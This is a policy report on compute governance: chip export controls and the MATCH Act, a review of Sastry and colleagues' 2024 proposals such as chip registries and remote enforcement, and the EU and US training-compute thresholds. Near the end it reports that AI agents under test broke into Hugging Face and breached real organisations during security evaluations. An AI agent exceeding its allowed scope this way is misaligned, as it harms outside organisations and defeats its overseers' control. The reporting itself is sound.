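In 2022 the Bureau had promised to replace its own controls with common ones if an international regime adopted them. The obvious regime was the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia was a member and could block any change, and by October 2022 many of the other members were arming Ukraine or imposing sanctions on Russia. Even without the war, a measure aimed at China would have been a poor fit for an arrangement that targets no particular country.

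The United States therefore negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, the two countries that mattered most for chipmaking tools. Both agreed in January 2023 to add export controls, but the three governments never published the terms.

Japan required licences to export 23 types of chip-making equipment from 23 July 2023. Japanese companies supply equipment for nearly every stage of production, and the list covers cleaning, depositing layers, etching and testing as well as lithography. The regulation does not name China, but China is not among the 42 friendly destinations exempt from the stricter procedure. In 2024 Japan added more items, including scanning electron microscopes for examining chips.

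The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September 2023. They covered ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines, which print chip patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. These are a generation behind the extreme ultraviolet machines that ASML had never been able to sell to China. In October 2023 the United States claimed jurisdiction over two older immersion models if they contained any US parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. The Netherlands took over the licensing of those two models in September 2024, and in April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls.

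Wassenaar members that supported controlling an item each added it to their own national control lists, which did not require Russia's vote. Spain, France, the United Kingdom and Canada did this in 2023 and 2024, mainly for quantum computers, certain transistor technology and chip-making equipment. The United States followed in September 2024 with a licensing exemption for countries that had equivalent controls, which gave other governments a commercial reason to join. This approach is quicker than Wassenaar, but controls vary more between countries because each chooses its own items and dates.

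The European Union has a common list of controlled items, but member states decide on licences. The Dutch tool controls are a national measure, which EU law permits on grounds of public security. In September 2025 the European Commission added to the common list many of the items that Wassenaar members had been unable to agree on. The EU has no counterpart to the US ban on selling AI chips to China.

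Taiwan, which is not a member of Wassenaar, relied for years on TSMC's compliance with US law. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on its own list of buyers that need a licence. South Korea has been more reluctant. Samsung and SK hynix have large memory factories in China, which need US permission to bring in tools. Washington gave them an open-ended waiver in 2023 and replaced it with yearly approvals for 2026. The factories give South Korea strong reasons to avoid antagonising either the United States or China.

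The allies mostly control chipmaking tools and leave AI chips to the United States. The resulting gap is limited because US companies design most of these chips and the foreign direct product rule covers those that TSMC makes. The gaps in the tool controls are worse. US rules bar US toolmakers from servicing their equipment in advanced Chinese factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for machines they could no longer sell there.

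The delay and the differences seem to have weakened the controls, judging by sales figures. A US House committee found that China bought 70 percent of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022, according to AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). The five largest toolmakers, three of them American, sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 39 percent of their revenue. Much of this was lawful equipment for ordinary chips, but the committee also found that five companies Washington had restricted for military ties were among the top 30 customers of each toolmaker.

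### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to get the allies to match US controls. By late November its sponsors expected it to pass as part of the yearly defence bill.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would forbid sales of immersion lithography machines to anyone in China and name five Chinese companies in the law itself: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Their factories, subsidiaries and affiliates would face a presumption of denial for equipment, spare parts and technical support. The rule would cover new subsidiaries automatically, whereas officials now have to assess each one. An amendment removed the original bill's country-wide ban on a type of etching tool.

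Commerce would first have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers. If talks failed, the United States would apply its rules to their machines through the foreign direct product rule. The Senate version is somewhat gentler, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. It allows up to 90 more days under certain conditions, and it imposes the controls only if diplomacy is exhausted and more delay would materially harm US security. It would also require a licence for repairs and software updates at designated factories, rather than ban servicing outright. Officials would normally refuse the licence. They could make exceptions, for example for a safety repair, but an ASML customer in China could hardly rely on them.

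ASML gets a large share of its revenue from China. Zhang puts China at 29.1 percent of its sales in 2025, with about 20 percent expected for 2026. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33 percent of €32.7 billion for 2025, and the two figures may count different kinds of sales. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or nearly €5 billion based on 2025 revenue. But IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that service income in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Dassen's figure therefore probably includes lost sales of machines that customers would not buy without a service contract.

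The Dutch government has rejected the bill as a breach of its sovereignty and wants to keep deciding case by case. In November its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that he aimed to stop the bill from passing. Dutch critics point out that Washington lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China while it asks ASML to give up its customers there. The complaint is fair, because if the purpose is to deny China computing power, selling it finished chips works against a ban on the tools to make them.

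A law would also be harder to loosen than a rule. ChinaTalk stresses that the bill would keep existing tool controls in force whatever a later president wanted. Supporters see this as its main benefit, because the present administration has made no major update to the controls since taking office. But a law can also keep outdated requirements in place, as the supercomputer law of 1997 did when it kept officials inspecting machines that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

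### Chinese output and the case for denial

Supporters of broad denial begin their case with lithography. No Chinese machine confirmed to be in volume production could replace ASML's immersion models, which SMIC uses to make 7-nanometre processors, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips. IO+ reports that more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in China, after purchases of more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026. A ban on new machines alone would now come late, because CXMT and YMTC are said to have stockpiled enough for three years of growth. A ban on servicing would have more effect, since without maintenance the share of working chips from these factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

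Supporters of stricter controls also argue that half-measures invite workarounds. Nvidia's A800 and H20, designed to stay within the 2022 and 2023 limits respectively, support this. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually drives ASML out of the market. If he is right, the Dutch would lose their Chinese customers anyway, and holding back on controls would preserve only a few more years of sales.

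The opposing argument is that cutting off ASML's sales would help Chinese toolmakers. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its output on an untried local machine. If it lost that option, local toolmakers would have a guaranteed customer who would put up with defects and help to fix them. Dassen argues that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese competitors in this way. He has an obvious interest, but the concern predates the bill. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau published a congressional comment that products from China and elsewhere would fill the gap left by US ones, and replied that it shared concerns about unilateral US controls. Chinese engineers might also take apart and copy scanners that ASML no longer maintained, and foreign toolmakers would lose revenue that pays for their research.

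The figures on Chinese output show a shortage of AI chips so far. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each one equalled an H100, which is a generous assumption, they would add little more than 1 percent to the 15 million H100-equivalents the world had by January 2026. Some of Huawei's chips also contained TSMC parts and Korean memory obtained before the rules of December 2024 and January 2025 closed those routes, so its output to that point overstates what China could make alone.

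Chinese chipmaking has kept advancing despite the controls. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had moved beyond its 7-nanometre process without using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, although the new chips were less dense than the 5-nanometre chips of TSMC and Samsung. Reuters reported the same month that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

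Neither side can prove its case from this record, because nobody knows how fast China would have moved without the controls. China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily by 2014, eight years before the first rule, though the controls probably gave that effort more customers and more urgency. China is short of chips now, while the competing industry that critics predict would appear mostly around 2030 or later. How much weight to give each depends a good deal on when the most dangerous AI capabilities arrive. A government that expects them within a few years has much more reason to accept a stronger Chinese industry later than one that expects them in the 2040s.

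## What the 2024 review by Sastry and co-authors found in place and missing

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 14 February 2024, four months after the second US chip rule. Sastry and colleagues examined what governments could do with control over AI chips besides keeping the chips from a rival. They described twelve possible measures, most of them untried, and acknowledged what could go wrong.

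### The authors and the policies they found

Five of the nineteen authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, a company that any rule on large training runs would bind. Most of the others, including the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, came from universities and research institutes. The authors warned that being an author did not mean accepting every claim. They also said that they "vary significantly" on which of the twelve measures, if any, would be desirable, so the review is best read as a catalogue of options.

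Sastry and co-authors found four kinds of policy already in use. Governments were paying for chip factories and computers in their own countries, because a country that relies on foreign data centres is vulnerable to spying, price rises and political pressure. The EU and the United States had each provided $50 billion in subsidies for chipmaking. Governments were also subsidising computing for researchers outside the big technology companies, by building public machines or giving out credits for commercial clouds. Credits take effect sooner but strengthen Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The other two policies were the US export controls and the reporting duties in the US executive order of October 2023.

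The authors judged that most of this served countries that wanted to prosper from AI or keep adversaries from misusing it, and that only a few countries, mostly rich ones, were doing it. Of the four policies, only the reporting duties dealt mainly with dangers from AI itself.

Public spending on computing has grown since the review. In February 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. That July Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, and in August the US government turned chip subsidies into a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. This money buys capacity and some independence, but it does not give regulators information about what private developers are doing.

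### Three capacities and twelve mechanisms

Sastry and colleagues sorted their ideas by what each would help a government to do.

| Capacity | Meaning | Mechanisms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Knowing who develops and uses advanced AI, and how | Estimates from public information; reports by cloud companies and developers; an international chip registry; privacy-preserving workload monitoring |
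| Allocation | Changing who gets compute and for what | Favouring beneficial projects; redistributing access across and within countries; changing the pace of AI progress; a joint international project |
| Enforcement | Preventing breaches of the rules or responding to them | Limits on chip-to-chip networking; remote enforcement in hardware; multiparty control of training; conditions that cloud companies enforce |

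Allocation has the least to do with oversight, but it includes one of the review's most drastic ideas, a "compute reserve". One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market price and decide when to release them. Officials would assess the evidence regularly, perhaps every six months. If AI seemed to be advancing too fast for society to adapt, they might fill half of each order and hold back the rest for at least another six months. Meanwhile, the reserved chips could render graphics or run less risky AI projects.

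A simple production quota would also slow progress, but it would discourage investment in new factories and leave governments unable to choose the buyers. The reserve avoids both problems, but the purchases would raise chip prices, and the stock would lose value as better chips came out. It would also give officials control over the pace of an entire technical field, a power that societies rarely grant. The joint project, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, raises a similar worry, because an oppressive government might capture an organisation that held the world's most capable models.

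### What regulators could see

A government can learn a lot from company announcements and satellite images. But most AI developers rent their chips, so knowing who owns a data centre does not reveal who is training a model there. The review therefore discusses requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers and report heavy use. If a model caused harm, officials could then find the company hosting it and have the model shut down.

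Reporting was the untested idea closest to ready, since cloud companies already counted chip-hours for billing and the US order already required some reports. The authors mainly feared that leaks might spread the capabilities reporting was meant to keep in check. A regulator that collected every large developer's figures would be an attractive target for spies, and an official who left to join a competitor could take secrets along.

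Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty hardware measures on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud billing records received the top rating. But each cloud company's records cover only its own machines, so a customer can split a job among several companies and no one company's records will show all of it. A developer that uses its own data centre does not appear in them. Ansari also found that the EU, the US order and Britain's voluntary scheme all depended on compute figures that companies reported themselves and that no government had an independent technical way to check.

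An international chip registry would instead require makers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer of an advanced AI chip. Auditors could use these records to find where a chip went missing and who was responsible. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to forge, possibly based on a "physically unclonable function", which turns tiny manufacturing differences into a fingerprint. Sastry and colleagues said that marking chips cheaply and safely was still an open problem. They were more worried that a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse the registry than about unregistered "ghost chips", because so few factories can make anything comparable.

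A registry of new chips would also miss those already sold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts the review's case for governing compute but still lists "Where is the compute?" among its open questions. It also leaves open how many chips authorities could not quickly locate.

Even a perfect registry would not show what the chips were doing. Workload monitoring is meant to show this, but a chip receives only a stream of very basic instructions, and a crude attempt to interpret them could expose users' private data. The authors called such attempts "potentially disastrous" and looked for indirect signs instead. A customer who has used too few chip-hours cannot have trained a leading model. Clusters that serve the public have constant internet traffic, whereas training clusters mostly read data stored on site. Chips might also keep a hard-to-fake cryptographic log that a developer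 could later show to inspectors.

Sastry and co-authors considered many of these techniques immature. Ansari reports that classifiers have since recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. At that rate, a cloud company screening 10,000 jobs would misclassify about 500. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work, the ones a regulator most needs to find.

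### What regulators could stop

Sastry and colleagues were much less confident about enforcement through hardware, which they called "highly speculative". Its appeal is that a restriction built into a chip could apply wherever the chip went, so a government would not have to choose between unrestricted sales and no sales.

Limits on chip-to-chip networking would target large training runs. A chip would exchange data at full speed with an approved set of chips and very slowly with any others. A hospital could use its small cluster normally, but a buyer could not combine many such clusters to train a leading model. The 2022 US limit on link speed was far cruder, and buyers could still build large clusters from A800 and H800 chips despite their slower links.

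Sastry and co-authors did not specify how slow the outside connection should be, and feared that a limit would hamper harmless work that also needs many chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for public comments on limits of this kind with its 2023 rule. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), experts disagreed considerably about whether such limits would work, with some worried about confidentiality and others about circumvention.

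New training methods may also weaken them. If separate groups of chips exchange results every 500 steps instead of after every step, they need about one five-hundredth of the bandwidth between them, so the bandwidth limit has to be far stricter to stop them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) does not settle how far such methods can keep up with the largest conventional runs. It calls for customer checks, workload monitoring and on-chip functions to detect these methods. Research on all three is at an early stage.

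Remote enforcement would let a regulator switch a chip off. A small extra processor on the chip would hold a digitally signed licence, which the regulator would renew periodically. If the licence expired or was false, the chip would slow down or stop. The cryptography existed, but nobody had shown that the whole system could survive attack by an owner with physical access to the chip.

Ansari describes a design with 10,000 security blocks spread across a chip, each using fewer than 40,000 transistors and tracking how much more computing the chip's owner may do. Together they would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion, so space on the chip is not the obstacle. The H100 already counts its own operations, but those counters were designed for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months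 to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms and four more years for the new chips to spread widely. If development had begun when the review came out, the new chips would be widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032.

Sastry and co-authors feared that criminals, or an AI system that had escaped control, could use the same switch to disable computers on which people depend. They thought remote enforcement might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes mechanisms that examine what a chip is computing as a government-mandated security vulnerability at the least and, at worst, a backdoor for surveillance of all AI computing on those chips. Ansari responds to concerns about tampering by settling for hardware that reveals interference, as in nuclear inspections, rather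 than hardware that nobody can break. That makes the engineering easier, but it does not prevent surveillance by the government that holds the keys.

Under multiparty control, a large training run could start only after several parties, such as the developer, a regulator and an independent auditor, had digitally signed it. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks that need more than one authorised person to open. Sastry and co-authors presented this as an idea for extreme circumstances. It would prevent a developer from making a decision alone that could harm everyone, but any of the parties could also block useful work. The parties would need enough information about the planned run to judge it, and some of that information might be commercially secret. The co-authors suggested research into "zero-knowledge" proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the information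 behind it.

Cloud companies could enforce some rules with their existing systems and no new chips, for example by asking for a safety audit before a customer launches a model on a large scale. Because these companies earn money by granting access, Sastry and co-authors wanted regulators to set the conditions.

### Risks and guardrails

The authors worried about privacy, trade secrets and the concentration of control because many of these measures would give somebody more information or power. Large companies might use the rules against smaller competitors. A threshold that covers few companies today may later cover much of the industry, as ordinary AI work takes more compute.

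The measures might also fail because better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of any given capability every year. Oversight of large clusters remains useful if the main danger comes from the most capable models of the day, because the leading developers apply the better algorithms to even larger clusters. But if the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, more and more people will be able to reach it with hardware that no regulator monitors.

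Some dangerous abilities may never need much hardware. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used to train models like GPT-4. Developers can also lose control of a large model after training it. With $200 and a single chip, researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which anyone could download. Restrictions on large clusters would not have prevented either project. Denying chips also gives buyers a reason to smuggle them, rent them abroad or make their own.

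The authors proposed five guardrails:

- Leave small-scale AI computing and non-AI chips alone.
- Use methods that protect privacy, such as a check that tells the regulator only whether a company has complied.
- Restrict compute in advance only where the possible harm is too great for later fines or compensation.
- Review the controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year.
- Limit regulators' powers, preferably by statute, and provide for court review, whistleblower protection and public reports.

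To show how narrow the rules could be, Sastry and co-authors estimated that data-centre AI chips were fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. They also wrote that renting enough compute for 10^26 operations, the main reporting threshold in the US order, would cost at least $100 million. Their assumptions, H100s running at 30 percent of peak speed and rented at $5.60 an hour, give about $520 million. The $100 million figure matches a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, their estimate for GPT-4. Either sum is far more than a consumer or a university laboratory could pay.

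The authors accepted that if small-scale computing stays unregulated, as the first guardrail requires, dangerous abilities will eventually become available on it. They therefore saw compute governance largely as a way to delay such abilities, and wanted society to use the time, and the most powerful chips, to build defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Regular review is also a weak safeguard if officials merely follow the market, as they did with the supercomputer limits.

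### Chips and uranium

An appendix to the review compares compute with uranium. Enrichment turns uranium ore into reactor fuel or bomb material, and training on chips turns data into a model. Chips correspond to centrifuges, and data centres to enrichment plants.

| Point of comparison | Uranium | AI chips and models | Does it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production | Slow, difficult and expensive | Also slow, difficult and expensive | Yes |
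| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers for each dual-use item under the Nuclear Suppliers Group | A single company at some steps | Better for chips |
| Measurement | Enrichment level indicates suitability for a bomb | Compute is a rough guide to capability | Partly |
| Detection | Radiation can give material away at a border | Chips are not radioactive | No |
| Copying | A bomb design is useless without the material | Anyone with the weights can copy the model | No |
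| Uses | A narrow range | A very wide range | No |

The biggest weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that AI models can be copied. A country that steals a bomb design still has to enrich uranium, whereas a thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training. Chip controls can therefore do much more to prevent new models than to contain existing ones. Sastry and colleagues concluded that developers needed strong cybersecurity and that governments should act before the weights of dangerous models became widely available.

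Sastry and co-authors were nonetheless encouraged by the nuclear record, and Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) also describes inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. The inspectors discovered several violations and helped to reverse most of them, though not North Korea's. But their inspections are meant to stop countries without nuclear weapons from diverting civil nuclear material to military programmes. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which would be the equivalent of nuclear-armed states. Under a direct copy of this system, inspectors would monitor other countries and largely miss the biggest training runs.

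AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, rejects the comparison. It argues that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and points to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Smuggling alone does not invalidate the comparison, since North Korea also built its nuclear programme partly through illegal networks. The commentary's stronger point is that an export cartel works only while nobody else can make the product, and Chinese companies may eventually be able to make good enough chips.

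The commentary also notes that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Partially denying a country chips therefore has some value, because a country with fewer chips gets less out of AI. The drawback is that there is no agreed amount of compute at which AI inspectors should raise an alarm, whereas nuclear inspectors can estimate "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

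Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and defended the comparison against such criticism. Hatz argues that it can be useful even where the technologies differ, because failed efforts also offer lessons. For example, the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, a US proposal after the Second World War for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. China could object in the same way to a chip agreement that locked in the US lead. Hatz also notes that Sastry and colleagues borrowed only the general logic of controlling a scarce input and acknowledged the comparison's limits. Haydn Belfield, one of the 2024 review's main authors, has since gone further. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the comparison to argue for an international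 agency and an agreement on secure chips, though he sees no need for governments to commit to either soon.

### Inference and the time available

The review concentrates on training, and developers have since found more ways to improve a model's answers by spending compute when it is in use. They can let it reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that a measure based on training alone will underestimate such models, and suggests a rough alternative:

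capability score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b express how much each kind of compute contributes. If they were equal, a developer could use a tenth of the training compute and make up for it with ten times the inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds are still useful for initially selecting models but cannot support a system of oversight on their own.

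This is a more serious problem for thresholds than for hardware oversight. Heavy inference also needs many chips, which are often rented, so checks on cloud customers could cover it. Sastry and colleagues had already noted that a small model given many attempts can match a large model given fewer. They emphasised training because no regulator could find every user of a finished model.

A month after the review, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argued in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that compute governance was particularly important because it was feasible. Ansari's ratings support the claim of feasibility for cloud records, but much less for functions built into chips. The tools a treaty would need most, such as secure on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are the least mature. Time may be the harder constraint, because Ansari expects these tools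 to take about as long to develop and spread as the present concentration of chipmaking may last. If so, governments that wait for a treaty before paying for the research could find too many chip factories outside their control.

### The gaps in February 2024

- Regulators had no independent check on the compute that companies reported, and no reliable way to discover a run that a company had kept quiet.
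- The US reporting duties rested on an executive order, which a later president could revoke.
- Nobody kept a complete record of where exported AI chips had gone.
- The United States had ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers but had not brought them into force.
- No proven method could show what an uncooperative owner's cluster was computing without exposing sensitive data.
- No regulator could limit the use of an AI chip through the chip itself after its sale.
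- No agreement between states provided for counting AI chips or inspecting data centres.
- Controls on large amounts of compute did not reach small specialised models or copies of published ones.

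## Reporting and safety duties set by training compute, 2023 to 2026

A government learns little from chip export controls about what its own companies are training. Since October 2023, several governments have tried to find out by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer must report to officials or take safety measures. These rules apply to domestic developers, and most address systemic risk rather than a rival state.

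### The US executive order of October 2023

President Biden set the first such threshold on 30 October 2023, in an order that appeared in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the government can demand information from industry for national defence. Any of the following triggered a duty to report:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
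- a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations;
- a computing cluster in a single data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

Developers had to describe their current and planned training, report who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of large clusters had to report the location and computing power of each, according to Data Center Dynamics.

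About 101,000 H100s can perform 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and half as many can with 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 101,000, running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days. The model and cluster thresholds therefore matched, in that the owner of a reportable cluster could finish a reportable training run in about a month. Because the cluster duty fell on the owner of the hardware, it gave officials a second source of information when a developer rented its chips.

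The lower biological threshold was meant to cover specialised models that might be hazardous at a small scale. ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, well above the threshold, while AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23 and fell below it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security was also responsible for collecting the reports. It ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and then drafted a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes quarterly notices covering a company's plans for the next six months, followed by questions from the Bureau. The draft kept the 10^26 threshold but raised the link-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. The answers would have covered development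 work, cybersecurity and red-team results, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*. Companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm that, according to the summary in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*.

The Bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Two related measures developed separately: identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and a January 2025 export control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

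Executive Order 14409 followed in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order creates a category of "covered frontier models" and expands voluntary oversight of them, without requiring formal licensing or approval before release. Neither this order nor the earlier one gave federal officials a lasting right to be told about large training runs.

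### How the European threshold works

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its compute threshold by statute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to judge whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose.

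A provider, meaning a company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the higher threshold or of learning that it will. It can argue in the same notice that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end when the provider hears that the Commission has accepted the argument, but if the Commission rejects it, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

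The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act can therefore correct mistakes in both directions, which matters for the argument about whether compute is a suitable trigger.

Training compute can be estimated in two ways:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

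A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights, which explains the 6. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported using 30.84 million H100-hours. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, that comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two results differ by about 16 percent, and both are around four times the EU threshold.

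Deciding which computation to count is harder. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to the released model's weights, with specific exceptions. They warn that any fixed definition encourages developers to design around it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on the calculation, but they are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

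Under the Commission's criterion, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use more compute than the systemic-risk threshold to modify that model and still fall outside the criterion.

### A threshold that has not moved

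The Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure as technology develops. It can do so by delegated act, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the member states can block. In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would cover older models that probably posed no systemic risk and leave regulators with too many models to examine properly.

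By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In July the EU amended the AI Act for the first time, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk uses of AI, but the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. There is no sign that the Commission has since changed the threshold.

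Developers can plan around a fixed number. But if the Commission is late to update it, the Commission may spend its time on models that no longer matter, and a provider of an ordinary model has to argue that the duties should not apply to it.

### Duties and enforcement in Europe

Providers of models with systemic risk have four main duties beyond those for all general-purpose models. They must:

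- evaluate the model by recognised methods, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

These duties also apply to models with freely available weights. A provider can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by justifying another method. Models released on or after 2 August 2025 must comply from release, but providers of models already on the market before then, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, have until 2 August 2027.

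For the first year, the Commission could not issue fines. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. Draft procedural rules would let the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

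The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. One set of requests covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties.

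In July 2026 OpenAI agents being tested broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during security evaluations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches.

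The dispute arises because the Act applies to models placed on the market, which leaves out those still in development. The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly enough to include some internal use, such as in a process essential to a service the company sells. A security test of an unreleased model doesn't obviously fit that description. If the companies' lawyers are right, a model could do serious damage from inside a laboratory before the Act's duties applied to it, as Sastry and colleagues had worried.

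On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

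Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible next step, so the "investigation" reported in October apparently still consisted of information requests. In late November, an open letter from civil society groups urged the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

### American states and South Korea

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a compute threshold, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but relies mostly on disclosure. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois lawmakers took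 up the subject in SB 315. South Korea also chose 10^26 operations as the threshold for its AI Basic Act.

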